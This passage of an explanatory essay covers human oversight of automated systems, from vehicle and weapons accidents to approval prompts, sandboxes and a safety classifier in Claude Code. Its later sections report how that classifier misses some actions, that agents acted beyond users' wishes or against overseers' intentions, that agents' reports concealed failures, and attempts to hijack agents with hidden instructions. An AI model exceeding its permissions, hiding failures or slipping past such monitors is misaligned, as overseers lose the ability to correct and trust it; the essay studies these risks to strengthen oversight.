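| Tempe | It ignored people crossing away from a crosswalk and delayed braking | Brake in time, if watching the road |
| Cruise | It moved the car without ruling out a trapped person | Nothing before the car moved |
| Waymo in Austin | It let one wrong answer release the car | Keep the car stopped |
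| 737 MAX | It trusted one sensor and acted repeatedly | Cut the power, after finding the cause among several alarms |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Its criteria for a missile were too broad | Hold fire, but with little information and about a minute |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | It accepted a false track and fired automatically | Keep the launchers on standby |

The rule was at fault in every case, though the Austin findings are preliminary. Only Cruise's remote staff were completely unable to act in time. The 737 MAX and Tornado crews had the controls they needed but lacked the knowledge or time to use them well, so in practice both protections failed. In Tempe and Austin, a person could have prevented the error but did not. The commander in the F/A-18 case could have left the launchers on standby, but apparently did not realise what making them ready would do.

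Accidents are a biased sample, however. If a person corrects a bad rule, or a good rule compensates for a careless person, there is usually no crash to investigate. Pilots made such a correction on the Lion Air flight of 28 October, but what they learned did not reach the next crew. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often either protection fails, but they show that both can fail for the same reason. The bad sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the alarms that distracted the pilots, and the label that led Patriot's software to treat the Tornado as a threat was also the Patriot crew's main evidence about it.

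Several of the harmful actions were meant to make things safer. MCAS was supposed to prevent the nose from rising too far, the Cruise car was clearing the road, and the Patriot crew was defending itself against a missile. Designers therefore need to ask what a protective action will do if the machine has misread the situation. A stationary car should usually stay put and call a person. An air defence crew under real attack has no such safe option, so it needs a second source of information before it fires.

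### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the person likewise protects the system and the company behind it.

The Tempe case looks like an example. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody who had designed the one-second wait, switched off Volvo's braking or removed the second operator faced charges.

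But the operator was not the one with the least control. The operator had a working brake pedal and a clear view for more than five seconds, and could probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road, which was the main part of the job. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture.

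The term therefore describes how punishment was distributed better than it describes the operator's conduct. The operator deserved some of the blame, but Uber had also put one person in a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, removed two safeguards and rarely checked whether the operator was watching. Convicting the operator does nothing to discourage a company from making those choices again. Companies can also be held responsible outside criminal law, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but the public outcome was the conviction of one employee.

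The 737 MAX pilots are a better example of Elish's idea. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive said that crews had not completely followed the procedures. Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed, and neither crew had trained for the combination of alarms it faced. In this case, however, investigators and prosecutors looked beyond the pilots. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about MCAS. The only individual to stand trial, a former Boeing chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

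## How is human approval built into software agents?

People who use software agents often have a job like that of the operator in Uber's test car, who had to watch a road on which almost nothing went wrong. The agent does the work, and the person approves one step after another, nearly all of them harmless.

### How an agent works

A typical agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, and a harness, which is a program that acts on what the model writes. In *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic describes how the two interact in its programming agent, Claude Code. If a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the model might first request a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and passes the error messages back to the model, which then requests the relevant files, edits to them and another test run. Each of these requests is a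 tool call. For a larger task, the model may write a plan first and revise it as results come in.

The website jc-aiwiki summarises an Anthropic study in which Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before returning to its user. But the longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight.

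The model can only request an action, so the harness can check each request before carrying it out. Arkin's governor likewise checked a drone's attacks before the drone could launch them.

### Permission levels, sandboxes and undo

A harness can run a tool call at once, refuse it, or show the user a prompt and wait. Claude Code bundles these choices into six modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

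| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
| --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that pass an automated check, but no edits until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything that passes an automated check |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved beforehand; the harness refuses the rest |
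| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, unchecked |

In Manual mode, the user is in the loop for edits and most commands. In Auto mode, the user is on the loop, because the agent proceeds by itself but stops when the user presses Escape. A user who leaves it running overnight is out of the loop until morning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of capability. These modes support that argument, because the same model can work in any of them.

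Users can also confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, commands inside the sandbox can normally change files only in the project folder and contact only approved internet addresses. Because these limits apply whatever the agent is trying to do, commands can run inside the sandbox without an approval prompt. However, users had to switch the sandbox on, and if it could not start, Claude Code by default displayed a warning and ran the commands without it.

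Claude Code also logs every message, tool call and result, and copies files before editing them so that the user can restore them. Anthropic notes that this undo function does not cover files the agent changed through system commands, or most edits by helper agents. It also cannot reverse changes to a remote database. Undo is therefore most useful for ordinary edits, while an approval prompt or a block has to prevent irreversible actions.

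### What Claude Code does by default

Until August 2026, Claude Code started in Manual mode. It now starts ordinary interactive sessions in Auto mode, according to the November version of Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Unattended runs normally still start in Manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, the harness blocks any call that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance.

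Auto mode handles most tool calls in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It allows reading and most edits within the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks the action.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders, deleting cloud storage in bulk, or merging a change that no human has approved. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

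Users can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission has to be specific. Telling the agent "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) works only if the user also names the branch, or version of the project, to overwrite. Users can also add limits in the conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long conversation into a summary. A formal rule in the settings avoids this problem.

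OpenAI's programming agent Codex can pass requests for approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

### Why people stop reading prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, 39% of the time.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. Anthropic tested users' vigilance more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. In each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session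 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is called approval fatigue. After many harmless prompts, users learn that approving is safe and that reading is a waste of time. As in Wolfe's search experiment, people miss more when there is rarely anything to find. Suppose an agent asks for approval 60 times and only the last request matters. If a rule or an automated check handled the other 59, the important request would be the first one the user saw. By the testers' figures, the chance of a refusal would rise from about 5% to about 17%. That is a large improvement, but users would still approve most of the dangerous commands, so designers also have to make the remaining prompts easier to judge.

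Too many approval prompts can also lead users to turn off permission checks. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some system commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Supervision changes with experience too. In Anthropic's study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. According to the study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some of the change may come from users adjusting a default that required approval for every action.

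Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. They are not necessarily more attentive, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. The number of interruptions also does not show whether users stopped the right actions.

### Does using agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, because an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. To judge a single request, they may need to remember the plan, the earlier actions and the current state of the system, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. People who cannot keep up rely on shortcuts. They may assume that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

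Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, concluding that overseeing them weakens a person's ability to oversee. A programmer who no longer writes much code gets less practice at finding faults in it, and a beginner may never learn how.

Human approval can create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then review the next version even less carefully.

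The paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Anthropic's results support its claim that attention fades during a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, and includes programmers' accounts of their own experience and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is weak evidence of how well they would oversee an agent. The feedback loop is plausible but still a hypothesis.

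The paper proposes changes to both the software and the workplace. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of requesting approval for each command. Before a risky action, the software could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or prompt the user to state the assumption behind the approval. It could also check for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

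Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI so that somebody still understands it. They could also have each action approved by someone who does not benefit from it. A programmer working alone cannot separate these roles, because the same person wants the task finished and has to approve each step. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe oversight of agents more broadly than approval, as auditing finished work, monitoring agents in real time and steering them.

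Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their remedies have drawbacks. Timing people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and people who know they are being timed could wait before clicking. Users may also dislike the extra steps, as Buçinca's participants did.

### The case for fewer human approvals

Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by letting a classifier review most actions. In its experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

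The testers were not working on their own projects, however, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also benefits commercially when customers let its agent run longer. And the commands were clearly dangerous, which made them relatively easy for the classifier to recognize.

Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Newer versions may do better, but Anthropic conceded that the classifier could make things worse for someone who carefully reviews every action.

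Catching more of these actions would have meant more false alarms. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in Auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen Manual for riskier work. In a separate test by an outside company, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded in Auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the Auto mode result is mainly evidence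 about the models.

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that some security experts also want to rely less on human approval as companies prepare to run thousands of agents.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do alone, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The two sides disagree about whether people will be able to do that if a classifier handles nearly everything else, because they would be less tired but would also get less practice.

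Anthropic compared its classifier with people answering ordinary approval prompts, which Mitchell and colleagues also consider inadequate. Neither group tested how well people decide when they see only a few important decisions, each shown with the relevant facts. The evidence favours the classifier for routine commands, but it makes sense to use both the classifier and human approval for rare actions that could do serious damage, provided that the person gets a better prompt than the usual one.

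### What should the approver see?

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, some agents acted against their overseers' intentions in 2026, both in tests and in real use, and a human reviewer stopped the most serious case in one of the institute's tests. The institute warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

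Neely (2026) concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need context that does not come from the agent. If an agent has misunderstood its task, its explanation will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A user who relies on such a report is in a similar position to the Patriot crew that trusted the software's label for the Tornado.

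In the design Anthropic described in March, its classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of its calls, so neither a persuasive excuse nor a hostile web page could influence the classifier directly. When Anthropic included the omitted material, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. An agent's explanations may sway people in a similar way.

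The harness can also collect facts independently. Before running a command that could discard work not yet saved to the project's history, Claude Code checks for such work itself and gives the classifier the result. Such information could also help a person deciding whether to approve a command. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

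If the approval prompt for a command that deletes branches showed only the agent's description, such as "remove outdated branches", approving it would seem reasonable. The harness could instead show the user's original request beside the branches' names, their location and who last worked on them. A user who recognised a colleague's current project on the list would have good reason to refuse.

Designers have to check where each fact comes from. Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent wrote the tests, and a log is unreliable if the agent can edit it. Auto mode therefore needs its rule against the agent changing its own session records. The facts also have to fit on a screen that people will read. The agent's explanation can appear below them, since it may be the only account of what the command is for.
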